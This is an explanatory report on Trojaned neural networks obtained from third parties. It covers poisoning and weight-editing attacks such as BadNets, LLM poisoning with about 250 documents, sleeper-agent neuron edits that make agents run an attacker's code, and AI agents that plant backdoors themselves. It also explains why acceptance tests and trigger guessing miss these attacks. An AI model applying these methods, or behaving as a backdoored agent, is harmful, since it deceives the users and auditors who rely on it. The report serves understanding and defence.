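# Trojaned models from third parties: why users without expertise cannot audit them, and what run-time detection offers

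## What is a Trojaned model, and what does the attacker need?

A Trojaned model is a neural network with a Trojan, or backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that somebody deliberately built in. This behaviour appears only when an input contains a secret feature called the trigger. On other inputs, the model works as its user expects. The danger is mainly to people who paid a company to train their model or downloaded a finished one, because somebody else had the opportunity to insert a Trojan.

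A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function $\phi$. With two incoming numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$, a neuron computes $h = \phi(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$. In an image classifier, the first layer receives the pixels and the last gives a probability for each label. The label with the highest probability is the prediction.

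Training sets the millions or billions of weights in a modern network. A program runs the network on examples with known labels, measures the error, shifts each weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats. Developers then check whether the network works on new material by counting how many examples it gets right in a held-out test set, which is labelled data kept out of training. They rely on this count because they can't tell what the network will do with a given picture by reading its weights, as they might by reading source code.

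The running example here comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). A self-driving car uses a classifier that labels ordinary stop signs and speed limit signs correctly. But when somebody puts a particular sticker on a stop sign, the classifier labels it as a speed limit sign, and the car may drive through the junction without stopping. The sticker is the trigger. A picture of the stop sign with the sticker is a Trojaned input, and a picture without it is a clean input.

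Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for a clean input whose correct label is $y$, and $x + t$ for the same input with the trigger $t$ added. The supplier of a Trojaned model wants

$$f(x) = y \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(x + t) = y_t,$$

where $y_t$ is the label the attacker has chosen, the target. The plus sign is loose notation. A trigger can be a patch of pixels, but also a pair of glasses, a phrase in a text or a sepia tint over a whole photograph. Gu and colleagues also give a more general definition. A function $\mathcal{P}(x)$ equals 1 if the input has the secret property and 0 if it does not, and wherever it equals 1 the Trojaned model gives a different answer from the one an honestly trained model would have given. This version also covers an attacker who wants a wrong answer and does not care which.

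Some Trojans are source-specific, which means they activate only when the trigger appears on inputs from certain classes. For example, a sticker might make the model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign but have no effect on a yield sign. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe building such models for TrojAI, a research programme on Trojan detection run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. During training, they also put the trigger on images from the other classes so that the model would learn to ignore it there.

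Neither equation holds for every single input, so researchers measure how often each one does. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the model handles correctly. Attack success rate is the share of Trojaned inputs on which it does what the attacker wants. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) writes them as probabilities:

$$\text{CA} = \mathbb{P}\,[f(x) = y], \qquad \text{ASR} = \mathbb{P}\,[f(x+t) = y_t \mid y \neq y_t].$$

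The condition after the bar excludes inputs that already belong to the target class. If the model labels a speed-limit sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit, that is no evidence the sticker did anything.

The attacker needs both high accuracy on clean inputs and a high success rate on triggered ones. Users will reject a model that does poorly on their own tests, and a trigger that works one time in five is of little use. The two goals are easy to combine. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, stamped a small square on 600 of 50,000 training images of handwritten digits and relabelled all 600 as sevens. The trained network classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly, about as well as a network without a Trojan, and labelled 99.86% of stamped digits as sevens. Definitions have changed little since. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) still counts an attack as successful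 when it achieves a high success rate on triggered inputs and preserves performance on clean data.

### Who knows what

The attack has three roles: the user, the supplier, and whoever later presents the trigger. In Gu and colleagues' version, the user chooses the architecture (how many layers, of what kind), sends it to the supplier with the training data, and gets back the weights. Because the user does not fully trust the supplier, the user tests the model on a private held-out set and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches a threshold $a^*$. This threshold might come from the contract, experience in the field, or a simpler model that the user trained in-house.

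The supplier never sees that private set, but training the model properly for its main task is enough to pass. The supplier is otherwise free to add training examples, change the settings of the learning algorithm or write the weights directly. In this scenario, the supplier cannot add a second network to detect the sticker, because the user would see that the architecture had changed. The Trojan therefore has to fit into the same weights that the model uses for its main task.

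The user does not know the trigger. In *Neural Trojans*, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) explain that both the user and the vendor know what legitimate inputs look like, but only the vendor knows the illegitimate inputs that activate the Trojan. In their example, a malicious vendor trains a door's face-recognition system to accept a spy's face as that of an authorised person. The user tests the system with pictures of authorised people, and on those it behaves exactly as a clean system would.

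Finding an error would not prove that the model is Trojaned either, because users expect any neural network to make occasional mistakes. Liu and colleagues add that the buyer has no known-good copy of the network to compare with the suspect one.

The person who presents the trigger may be the supplier, an accomplice or anyone else who has learned what it is. They need no access to the model and no knowledge of machine learning, and may only have to walk up to a door or put a sticker on a sign. But someone does have to present the trigger while the model is in use. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) identify Trojans as the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. They also note that a trigger must be rare in normal operation.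 If every tenth stop sign had such a sticker, the model would fail in ordinary use and its users would become suspicious.

A supplier may also pass on a Trojan unknowingly if an insider or intruder has slipped a few doctored examples into its training data. Reese and colleagues point out that this can happen even to an organisation that trains its own models, since nobody can check every item in a dataset gathered from the internet. A supplier's honesty therefore does not establish that its model is clean.

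### Adversarial examples and ordinary poisoning

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. The attacker leaves the finished network as it is and looks for an alteration that exploits its weaknesses. Someone with no influence on the sign classifier's training could still search for a pattern of stickers that confuses it, but the pattern would have to fit that network's weaknesses. The supplier of a Trojaned model can choose any sticker and then train the model to respond to it. This freedom matters in the physical world, where a camera may not register a faint alteration of a few pixels but will pick up a bright sticker from most angles and in most light.

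An adversarial example made for one model often fools other models that do the same job. Li, Ma and colleagues (2021) argue in *NTD* that a trigger, by contrast, does not fool a model without the matching Trojan. They built a run-time detector on this observation.

The distinction is less sharp than these definitions suggest, because a single pattern, known as a universal adversarial patch, can fool an untampered model on many different inputs, much as a trigger would. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, liken such a patch to a "ghost" Trojan. They distinguish it from a real one because the attacker cannot choose what the patch looks like and because the patch usually succeeds less often.

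The overlap caused practical problems in the TrojAI programme. An image patch that reliably produced the wrong label could be exploiting either a Trojan or an adversarial weakness, and a badly trained network that kept confusing two classes could also look Trojaned. Reese and colleagues call false alarms a major issue throughout the programme, even though the organisers had trained their test models to be accurate and to resist adversarial inputs to keep these cases distinct. Whether a weakness is a Trojan depends on how it got into the model, and an inspector who has only the finished model cannot always determine that.

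Ordinary data poisoning is easier to distinguish from a Trojan. The attacker corrupts the training data to make the model worse at its whole job, as when a spammer wants to ruin a spam filter. Vassilev and colleagues observe that standard performance figures usually reveal this, because they drop sharply. A Trojan barely changes those figures. The terms are easy to confuse because poisoning the training data is also the most common way to plant a Trojan. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate defences, lists malicious training code and direct changes to the weights as other ways.

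### Access, audits and error rates

How a defender can look for a Trojan depends on their access to the model. A defender with white-box access can read the model's weights and the values that pass between its layers. A user who has downloaded the weights has this access, even if they lack the expertise to use it. A defender with black-box access, such as a user who sends pictures to the supplier's server, can only submit inputs and see the outputs.

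Papers use "white-box" and "black-box" to describe both attackers' and defenders' access. For STRIP, Gao and colleagues assume that the attacker has white-box access and full control of the training data, while the defender has black-box access.

Defences also differ in when they operate. An offline audit inspects the model before use to determine whether it is Trojaned. Run-time detection checks each input while the model is in use to determine whether that input is Trojaned. An auditor has to look for a trigger they have never seen, which may have any shape, size or position. A run-time check has the advantage that the attacker must include the trigger in an input, where the check can examine it. But by then the model is already driving the car, so the check has to catch the Trojaned input immediately.

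Such a check can go wrong in two ways, and each has its own rate. The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of Trojaned inputs that the check lets through. The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of clean inputs that it wrongly blocks. Suppose that 10,000 clean pictures of signs and 20 Trojaned ones reach the sign classifier, and that the check blocks 100 of the clean pictures and 19 of the Trojaned ones:

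$$\text{FRR} = \frac{100}{10{,}000} = 1\%, \qquad \text{FAR} = \frac{1}{20} = 5\%.$$

Of the 119 alarms, 100 are false despite both rates looking respectable, because clean pictures far outnumber Trojaned ones. The detector also missed one stop sign, which the model classified as a speed limit.

Li and colleagues judge a detector's effectiveness by how low its FAR is and its usability by how low its FRR is. A stricter threshold lowers the FAR but raises the FRR, because it stops more Trojaned inputs and more clean ones. One of the defences in *Neural Trojans* caught 99.8% of triggers but also flagged 12.2% of legitimate inputs, giving an FAR of 0.2% and an FRR of 12.2%. At that rate, it would wrongly block 1,220 of the 10,000 clean pictures above.

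When setting the threshold, a user with some clean pictures can estimate the FRR but can't measure the FAR for a trigger they have never seen. Researchers who plant their own Trojans can measure both, and they commonly fix the FRR in advance and report the resulting FAR. Gao and colleagues did this for STRIP, with a preset FRR of 1% and an overall FAR below 1%.

Some papers use true and false positive rates instead. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, recommends reporting both for trigger detection. If "positive" means the check flagged an input as Trojaned, the false positive rate is the FRR, and the true positive rate is one minus the FAR.

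### From Geigel to the papers of 2017

Geigel (2013) built an early neural network Trojan that was closer to conventional malware than to the sticker on the stop sign. He used a compromised dataset and modified code to encode a malicious payload in the network's weights, alongside the data for its intended task. A specific input then caused the encoded data to be interpreted as the payload.

The 2017 attacks did harm through the model's ordinary output, a wrong label when the attacker wanted one, so they needed no payload. Liu and colleagues took the name and the analogy from hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to computer chips. They also drew on work in which developers trained secret input-output pairs into a network as a watermark to prove ownership, and asked what a dishonest vendor might train into a model in the same way. Their Trojans activated in more than 99% of the cases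 where a trigger was present.

Gu and colleagues studied both outsourced training and downloaded models, and used traffic signs as their realistic case. Vassilev and colleagues credit them with the first attack that planted a Trojan by poisoning.

At about the same time, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* that an attacker can plant a backdoor just by adding some images to the training data, without knowing the model or the rest of the data. Adding around 50 images to a face-recognition training set of about 600,000 gave an attack success rate above 90%. They also showed that the trigger could be a physical object, such as a pair of reading glasses that makes the system identify the wearer as someone else.

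In their 2020 review, Gao and colleagues date the spread of these attacks to work from 2017. IARPA presented TrojAI to prospective research teams in February 2019. Its premise was that a third party develops the model and the buyer has to validate it.

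## How do users come to depend on models trained by others, and have Trojaned ones been found?

Few users train a large network from scratch, because they lack the computing power, the data or the skill. A language model with 13 billion weights is small by today's standards, but a common rule of thumb calls for training it on 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per weight, or 260 billion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, or roughly $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations in total. A single chip that sustained $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second would need more than a year and a half. Somebody also has to clean the text, choose the settings and notice when the run is going wrong.

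A classifier for road signs needs far less computing, but somebody still has to collect the pictures and label each one. Only a specialist can label medical scans.

Users therefore pay somebody else to train a model, or start from one that already exists. Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI concentrated on inspecting finished models because organisations that get their models from vendors or open repositories can often see little or none of the training data.

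### Six places where a Trojan can enter

In their 2020 review, Gao and colleagues grouped the attacker's opportunities into six "attack surfaces" by the stage of a model's life cycle that the attacker can reach.

| Attack surface | How the Trojan gets in | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| Code poisoning | A doctored software library plants it while the user trains | Part of the code, with no view of the data or architecture |
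| Outsourcing | The company hired to train the model plants it | The training data, the training process and the final weights |
| Pretrained models | The user downloads a model that already contains it | The published model, but not what the user does to it later |
| Data collection | Somebody gathers poisoned examples from volunteers or the web | Some of the training examples |
| Collaborative learning | A participant in joint training contributes poisoned data or updates | One or more participants |
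| Post-deployment | An intruder changes the weights of a model already in use | The memory of the machine that runs it |

Code poisoning requires the least access and could reach the most victims, because many developers build on the same few software frameworks. In collaborative learning, many devices train one model without handing over their data, as when Google trains word prediction on users' phones. This protects privacy but prevents the central server from checking whether a participant's data is poisoned.

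Post-deployment attacks change a model after it has been audited, so no audit before use can detect them. In one version, the attacker runs a program on the same server as the model and alters the model through a hardware fault called rowhammer, in which repeated access to one row of memory flips bits in neighbouring rows.

These routes can combine. A company hired to train a model may itself have used a doctored library or a poisoned dataset.

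### Outsourced training

When a user sends a supplier an architecture and data and gets back weights, the supplier controls the whole training process. Gao and colleagues consider this the easiest setting for an attacker, who can often reach an attack success rate close to 100%. The supplier can even train the model to evade known detectors.

Choosing the data and architecture gives the user little protection, since the supplier can still add its own training examples. The user could repeat the training and compare the two models, but a user able to do that would not have needed the supplier.

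Some suppliers do not release their models' weights. OpenAI, for example, has let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, or train it further, by uploading their own examples, but the resulting model stays on OpenAI's servers. Customers do not choose the architecture or the original training data, and they have only black-box access to the fine-tuned model, which means they can send it questions and read its answers but cannot inspect its weights.

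### Downloaded models

With a pretrained model, the supplier made all of these choices before the user came along. The user gets the weights and whatever documentation the supplier cared to write. Many people use such a model as it is. Others adapt it through transfer learning, which reuses most of a network for a new task. Write the model as

$$f(x) = g(e(x)),$$

where $e$ stands for the earlier layers, which turn a picture into a list of useful features, and $g$ for the last layers, which turn those features into a label. A carmaker might download a network trained on millions of general photographs, keep $e$, and train a new $g$ on a few thousand pictures of road signs. If the supplier has tampered with $e$ so that a sticker distorts the features, the new sign classifier inherits the distortion.

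Adapting a Trojaned model takes away some of the attacker's control, so users who skip this step are less protected. In an early attack by Yingqi Liu and colleagues, which Gao and colleagues review, the trigger still lowered the accuracy of an adapted model. But it could not steer that model to a chosen label, because the attacker did not know what the new labels would be. The sticker might make the carmaker's classifier misread a stop sign, but the attacker could not make it read "speed limit".

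An attacker can Trojan an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Liu and colleagues took a published model, reconstructed suitable training inputs from the model itself, and retrained part of it. An attacker can then republish the altered copy.

That market is large. Hugging Face (2026), whose website lets anyone publish models for others to download, reported that it had grown to 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. TheCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* reports 2.96 million public model repositories by August 2026, up from 2.43 million in January.

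Hugging Face found that its 200 most popular models, about 0.01% of the total, had 49.6% of all downloads, while about half of its models had fewer than 200 downloads each. According to TheCUBE Research's report, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026. This small and fairly old model converts text into numbers so that programs can compare meanings. It has fewer users than downloads because the site counts any web request for a model's files as a download, and automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. Still, a Trojan in such a model could end up in many products whose owners have never heard of the model.

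Users also depend on people who repackage models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) compiled Hugging Face's download history from June 2020 to August 2025. Drawing on that research, Hugging Face reports that the share of downloads going to models from independent or unaffiliated developers rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Many of these developers take a well-known model, compress it to run on cheaper hardware or adapt it to a new task, and publish the result. Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 151,448 such derivatives, according to a Hugging Face count quoted by Constellation Research. Someone who believes they are running Alibaba's model may be running a stranger's version of it, so the original developer's reputation offers less assurance than it seems to.

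### How an honest supplier passes on a Trojan

A supplier who gathers text from the public web can't read all of it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how little poisoned text such a supplier would have to overlook for an attack to work. They trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, each on about 20 tokens per weight. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

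Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The model was meant to learn to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. To test this, the researchers compared the perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is) of the model's output with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

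The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The number of documents needed hardly changed with model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make poisoning impractical as training sets grow. At 0.1%, a figure from previous work, the attacker would have needed 260 million poisoned tokens for the largest model. The 250 documents contained 420,000, about 600 times fewer. If the number of documents needed is constant, a larger training set gives the attacker more places to insert them.

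Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the amount of clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

Getting text into the training data seems feasible too. Carlini and colleagues (2023) estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, a standard part of training sets.

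The experiments did not amount to a complete attack on a commercial model. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complex one might need more poisoned examples. Developers also train a model further before release to make it helpful and safe, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a Trojan planted in the original data would survive that. In a separate experiment on a 6.9-billion-weight model, further training on clean text slowly weakened a Trojan that switched the output from English to German. The study does establish that poisoned data can be far too scarce for an honest supplier to notice by sampling the training data.

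### Malicious files and Trojaned weights

Reports of "backdoored models" on public websites often concern malware in a model file rather than a Trojan in a network's weights. Microsoft drew this distinction in February 2026, when it released research on scanning language models. A model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and an attacker can tamper with either. Malware in a model file can run on the user's computer as soon as the user loads the model, even if the neural network behaves normally or doesn't work at all.

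This is possible because some file formats can store instructions as well as numbers. A file in Python's "pickle" format, long a common way to save models, can contain code that the computer runs when it loads the file. Security companies have repeatedly found attackers exploiting this. In 2024 JFrog reported about a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face, including one that gave an outsider control of the machine that loaded it. In 2025 ReversingLabs found two more, which the site's own scanner had missed.

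Malware scanners can search for such code, and a file format that stores only numbers keeps it out. Neither measure helps against a Trojan in the weights, such as the one that makes the sign classifier misread a stop sign, because the weights are themselves only numbers.

The publicly known cases of Trojaned weights are demonstrations. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security altered GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The company named the altered model PoisonGPT and uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", which leaves out the "h". The altered model's accuracy on a standard test differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. PoisonGPT gave the false answer to an ordinary question, so it lacked the secret trigger of a true Trojan, but it showed how easily an altered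 copy could pass for a trusted one.

Later demonstrations have targeted AI agents, which can run commands as well as produce text. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning a capable agent model into a "sleeper agent" by editing fewer than ten neurons. The team repurposed rarely active neurons to recognise a trigger and output an attacker's command, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026). In one example, a change of date triggered the agent to download and run the attacker's code during a routine task. An intruder could make such an edit through a compromised account or storage system, so an honest supplier might distribute the altered weights without knowing. Microsoft had not seen attackers use this technique.

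### Why the lack of known cases is weak evidence

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker planting a Trojan in a model's weights outside research. How reassuring this is depends on how likely a real case would be to come to light. Suppose that $n$ Trojaned models are in use, and that each independently has a probability $d$ of public exposure. The chance of hearing about none of them is

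$$P(\text{no reports}) = (1-d)^n.$$

If there were 20 such models and each had a 20% chance of being exposed, the probability that none would be exposed would be about 1%, so a lack of reports would be surprising. If each had a 1% chance, that probability would be 82%, and we should expect no reports. These numbers are invented, but there are good reasons to think that $d$, the chance of exposure, is small.

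A Trojan in a model does nothing until somebody presents the trigger, which may happen once or never. If the trigger caused a car to crash, the carmaker might well conclude that the classifier had misread a dirty sign. Malware in a file is easier to catch because it contains recognisable instructions and often contacts an outside server, which partly explains why more cases of it are reported.

Those who do discover an attack may keep it to themselves. Banerjee, writing about sabotage more generally, suggests that the known cases suffer from survivorship bias because nobody hears about the most successful operations. Victims do not like to admit that somebody compromised their systems, and attackers have no reason to publicize their attacks.

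Trojaned weights may also actually be rare. A malicious file can give an attacker control of a computer at once, whereas a Trojan works only if somebody later gives the right model an input containing the trigger. Planting a Trojan has also required some knowledge of machine learning, though that obstacle is shrinking. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) describes work at Purdue and Stony Brook universities in which researchers told AI agents in plain language what a Trojan should do. The agents worked out which weights to edit and helped design a trigger too faint for people to see. For less than $30 each, they planted Trojans in open models that read images and text, including some used for content moderation, with attack success rates of up to 100%.

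## How does a supplier plant a Trojan, and why do acceptance tests miss it?

The best-known way to plant a Trojan is to train the model on ordinary examples mixed with ones that carry the trigger and a false label. Gu and colleagues built their BadNets this way in 2017. To Trojan the sign classifier, a supplier starts with a set $D$ of correctly labeled sign pictures. It copies a subset $S$ of the stop signs, adds the sticker to each copy, and labels the copies "speed limit".

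Let the loss $L$ measure how far the model's answer is from the label. An honest supplier trains the model to minimise the total loss on $D$. The dishonest one minimises

$$\underbrace{\sum_{(x,y)\in D} L\big(f(x),\,y\big)}_{\text{clean term}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{x\in S} L\big(f(x+t),\,y_t\big)}_{\text{trigger term}}.$$

The clean term falls as the model learns to label ordinary signs correctly, and the trigger term falls as it learns to label stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. Ordinary training reduces both together, so the supplier needs no special algorithm. Because the clean term measures almost the same thing as the user's acceptance test, minimising it also prepares the model to pass that test.

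When Gu and colleagues added more stickered copies to the training set, the model missed fewer triggers but made more mistakes on clean pictures. In their experiments on handwritten digits, the attack worked when triggered pictures made up 10% of the training set. In the STRIP experiments two years later, 1.2% was enough.

Because the user has fixed the architecture, the supplier can't add a separate network to detect the sticker. The experiments tested whether a single network with that architecture could both perform the user's task and detect the sticker.

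### What the BadNets experiments found

The digit experiments used a small standard network that, when honestly trained, labelled 99.5% of digits correctly. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and in some cases fell slightly. The network gave triggered digits the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time. In a harder version, the trigger made the network label every digit as the next one up, so it still had to recognise the digit before giving the wrong answer. It gave the attacker's label on more than 99% of triggered pictures, and its clean error was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the honest network.

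For the road signs, they trained a system that finds signs in a photograph and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note.

| Model | Clean accuracy, average (%) | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs (%) | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
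| Honest | 90.0 | 88.3 | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

The averages barely changed, and the flower model scored higher than the honestly trained one. But all three Trojaned models did worse on clean speed-limit signs, by 12 points for the bomb model. A user who checked each class separately might have noticed this, but without an honestly trained model for comparison, they would probably have blamed mediocre training.

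Gu and colleagues also put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The Trojaned model classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, although the researchers had added every sticker in its training images digitally.

Their last experiment tested whether the Trojan would survive transfer learning. A user downloads the Trojaned American classifier, keeps its early layers and retrains the later ones from scratch on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The retrained model labelled 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, compared with 72.7% for a model built the same way from a Trojan-free American classifier, so a user choosing between them by accuracy would have taken the Trojaned one. On signs with the trigger, accuracy fell to 61.6% for the Trojaned model and 70.2% for the Trojan-free one. Strengthening the Trojan cut accuracy on signs with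 the trigger to 45.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%.

### From road signs to language models

BadNets used small networks, and its digit task was a toy problem even in 2017. But its method of training on a mixture of clean and triggered examples also works on language models, where the trigger can be a phrase and the attacker's target can be almost any behaviour. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks in which the trigger is a set of short strings scattered through a conversation, or even the user's own act of training the model further.

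The TrojAI organisers planted one Trojan that made a language model answer the user's question correctly and then drift into an advertisement for a fictional product. According to Reese and colleagues, the model composed new advertisements to suit the question, beyond those in its training examples. A user who saw one might not recognise it as an attack.

A Trojan can make an agent take harmful actions. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which at most 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer's command line. The trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, and the planted behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The largest model, with 4 billion weights, produced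 the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of triggered requests. The rate for a single attempt would be lower, but an agent in daily use may meet the same trigger many times. A rare string of symbols worked much less well as a trigger, at 10.5%.

Ordinary tests did not expose the Trojan. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. The poisoned agents never produced the malicious command on a held-out set of ordinary command-line tasks.

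### Trojans that need no poisoned data

A supplier who controls the finished model can also write the Trojan into its weights. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) did this to trained image classifiers in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, without the original training data. They found neurons that contributed little to the model's normal answers and used them to connect the trigger to the target label. Across four datasets and four architectures, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time, and accuracy on clean inputs fell by about 3 percentage points at most. The work took minutes on simple networks and about an hour on a complex one.

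Microsoft's "sleeper agents" are a recent example. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the final block of an 8-billion-weight agent model. The edited model issued the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test sessions that contained the trigger and in none that didn't. On a 27-billion-weight model, the success rate reached 83.7%.

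A supplier can also alter the architecture itself. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues added a connection that carries the input picture directly to a late layer. When the picture contains a small checkerboard, this connection adds large numbers that swamp the normal calculation. The connection does not depend on trained weights, so retraining does not overwrite it.

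To compare their Trojan with a BadNet and a hand-edited model, they erased all of each network's weights and retrained it from scratch on clean photographs of faces. The BadNet and hand-edited Trojans disappeared because they existed only in the erased weights. Their architectural Trojan remained, and its trigger still reduced accuracy to that of random guessing. The 2025 survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* likewise concludes that such Trojans often persist after full retraining.

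Altering the architecture gives the attacker less control over the result. An attacker who doesn't know what weights the user will end up with can make the model fail but can't choose which wrong label it gives. An altered architecture is also easier to spot than altered weights. Reese and colleagues point out that most models use well-known published designs, so a buyer can compare the supplied architecture with the published one and ask the supplier to justify any difference. TrojAI therefore concentrated on Trojans in the weights.

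It is less clear how well a Trojan in the weights withstands the few extra rounds of training that most users would do. Hong and colleagues retrained their edited models on clean data for the same task and found that attack success fell by only about 11%. Bober-Irizar and colleagues retrained classifiers of German road signs on Belgian ones. The hand-edited Trojan vanished after a single pass through the data, while the BadNets Trojan faded slowly. These results may not conflict, because Hong and colleagues had designed their edits to withstand further training and the Belgian signs were a new task. A user can't rely on either outcome without knowing how the supplier planted the Trojan.

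Clean training data are therefore weak evidence that a finished model has no Trojan. Even if a carmaker inspects every training picture and finds nothing wrong, the supplier may have edited the model's weights after training or altered its design.

### Why a test set misses the trigger

An acceptance test can reveal a Trojan only if a test input happens to contain the trigger. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of natural inputs carry it, and that the user tests the model on $n$ inputs drawn at random. The probability that none of them carries the trigger is $(1-p)^n$, so the probability of including at least one is

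$$P(\text{at least one trigger}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

If one road sign in a million has the right sticker, and the carmaker tests 10,000 pictures, this comes to

$$1-(1-0.000001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.01,$$

or about 1%. To have a 95% chance of including even one such picture, the carmaker would need about three million, and somebody would have to label them all.

Users can also fail to notice the trigger when their test set includes it. The Trojan-free sign classifier in the BadNets experiments got about 10% of signs wrong, which would mean about 1,000 errors in a test of 10,000 pictures. One stickered stop sign would add one more. Even a user who examined every error by hand would see a misread stop sign with a bit of yellow paper on it among hundreds of dirty, distant and half-hidden signs.

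These figures are optimistic, because the attacker chooses the trigger and can make $p$ as small as they like. Gu and colleagues checked that the bottom right corner was dark in every clean digit picture before putting their bright pixel there. For that trigger, $p$ was zero in the ordinary data, so a test set drawn from that data would have missed it, whatever its size.

The calculation also assumes that test inputs resemble those the model will receive in use, but a trigger may be absent from the tests. The file paths in Hu and colleagues' experiment might appear every day on the computers of the company named in them, but never on the testers' computers. A sleeper agent triggered by a certain date will behave normally in every test before that day, unless the testers change their computers' clocks.

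Raising the threshold $a^*$ in the user's acceptance test does not help either, because it only rejects models that perform badly on their main task, and a Trojaned model can perform well. Three of the Trojaned models above scored slightly higher than their Trojan-free counterparts: the flower-triggered sign classifier, the Swedish classifier and Hu and colleagues' language model. Where a Trojan does lower accuracy, chance variation in test scores can hide the loss. On a test of 1,000 pictures, a classifier whose true accuracy is 90% will usually score between about 88% and 92%. The yellow-square Trojan lowered average accuracy by 0.7 points, which is smaller than that variation.

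Keeping the test set secret stops a supplier from training the model on the answers. But the supplier can still hide a Trojan by choosing a trigger that is unlikely to appear in the test, which requires only a general idea of what road signs look like.

### Why guessing fails too

A suspicious user might stop waiting for the trigger to turn up and try to find it by adding things to test inputs. For a language model, the candidates are at least countable. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are $30{,}000^k$ possible triggers of $k$ tokens, the figure that Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) give in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*. For three tokens,

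$$30{,}000^3 = 2.7\times 10^{13}.$$

At 1,000 trials a second, trying them all takes $2.7\times10^{10}$ seconds, or about 850 years.

| Trigger length | Possible triggers | Time at 1,000 trials a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 30,000 | 30 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 900 million | about 10 days |
| 3 tokens | 27 trillion | about 850 years |
| 4 tokens | 810 quadrillion | about 26 million years |

Many current models have vocabularies of 100,000 tokens or more, which multiplies the three-token figure by at least 37. The tester may also have to try each candidate on several reviews, because a phrase that turns one film review from negative to positive may simply be cheerful.

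The tester must also recognise the bad behaviour. This is easy with a classifier, because the tester can see that the model has labelled a stop sign as a speed limit. But an agent repairing a program can issue many different commands, and a harmful one may look routine.

Images allow even more possible triggers. A four-by-four square of grey pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, can take about $3.4\times10^{38}$ forms, and a trigger can also vary in position, size and shape.

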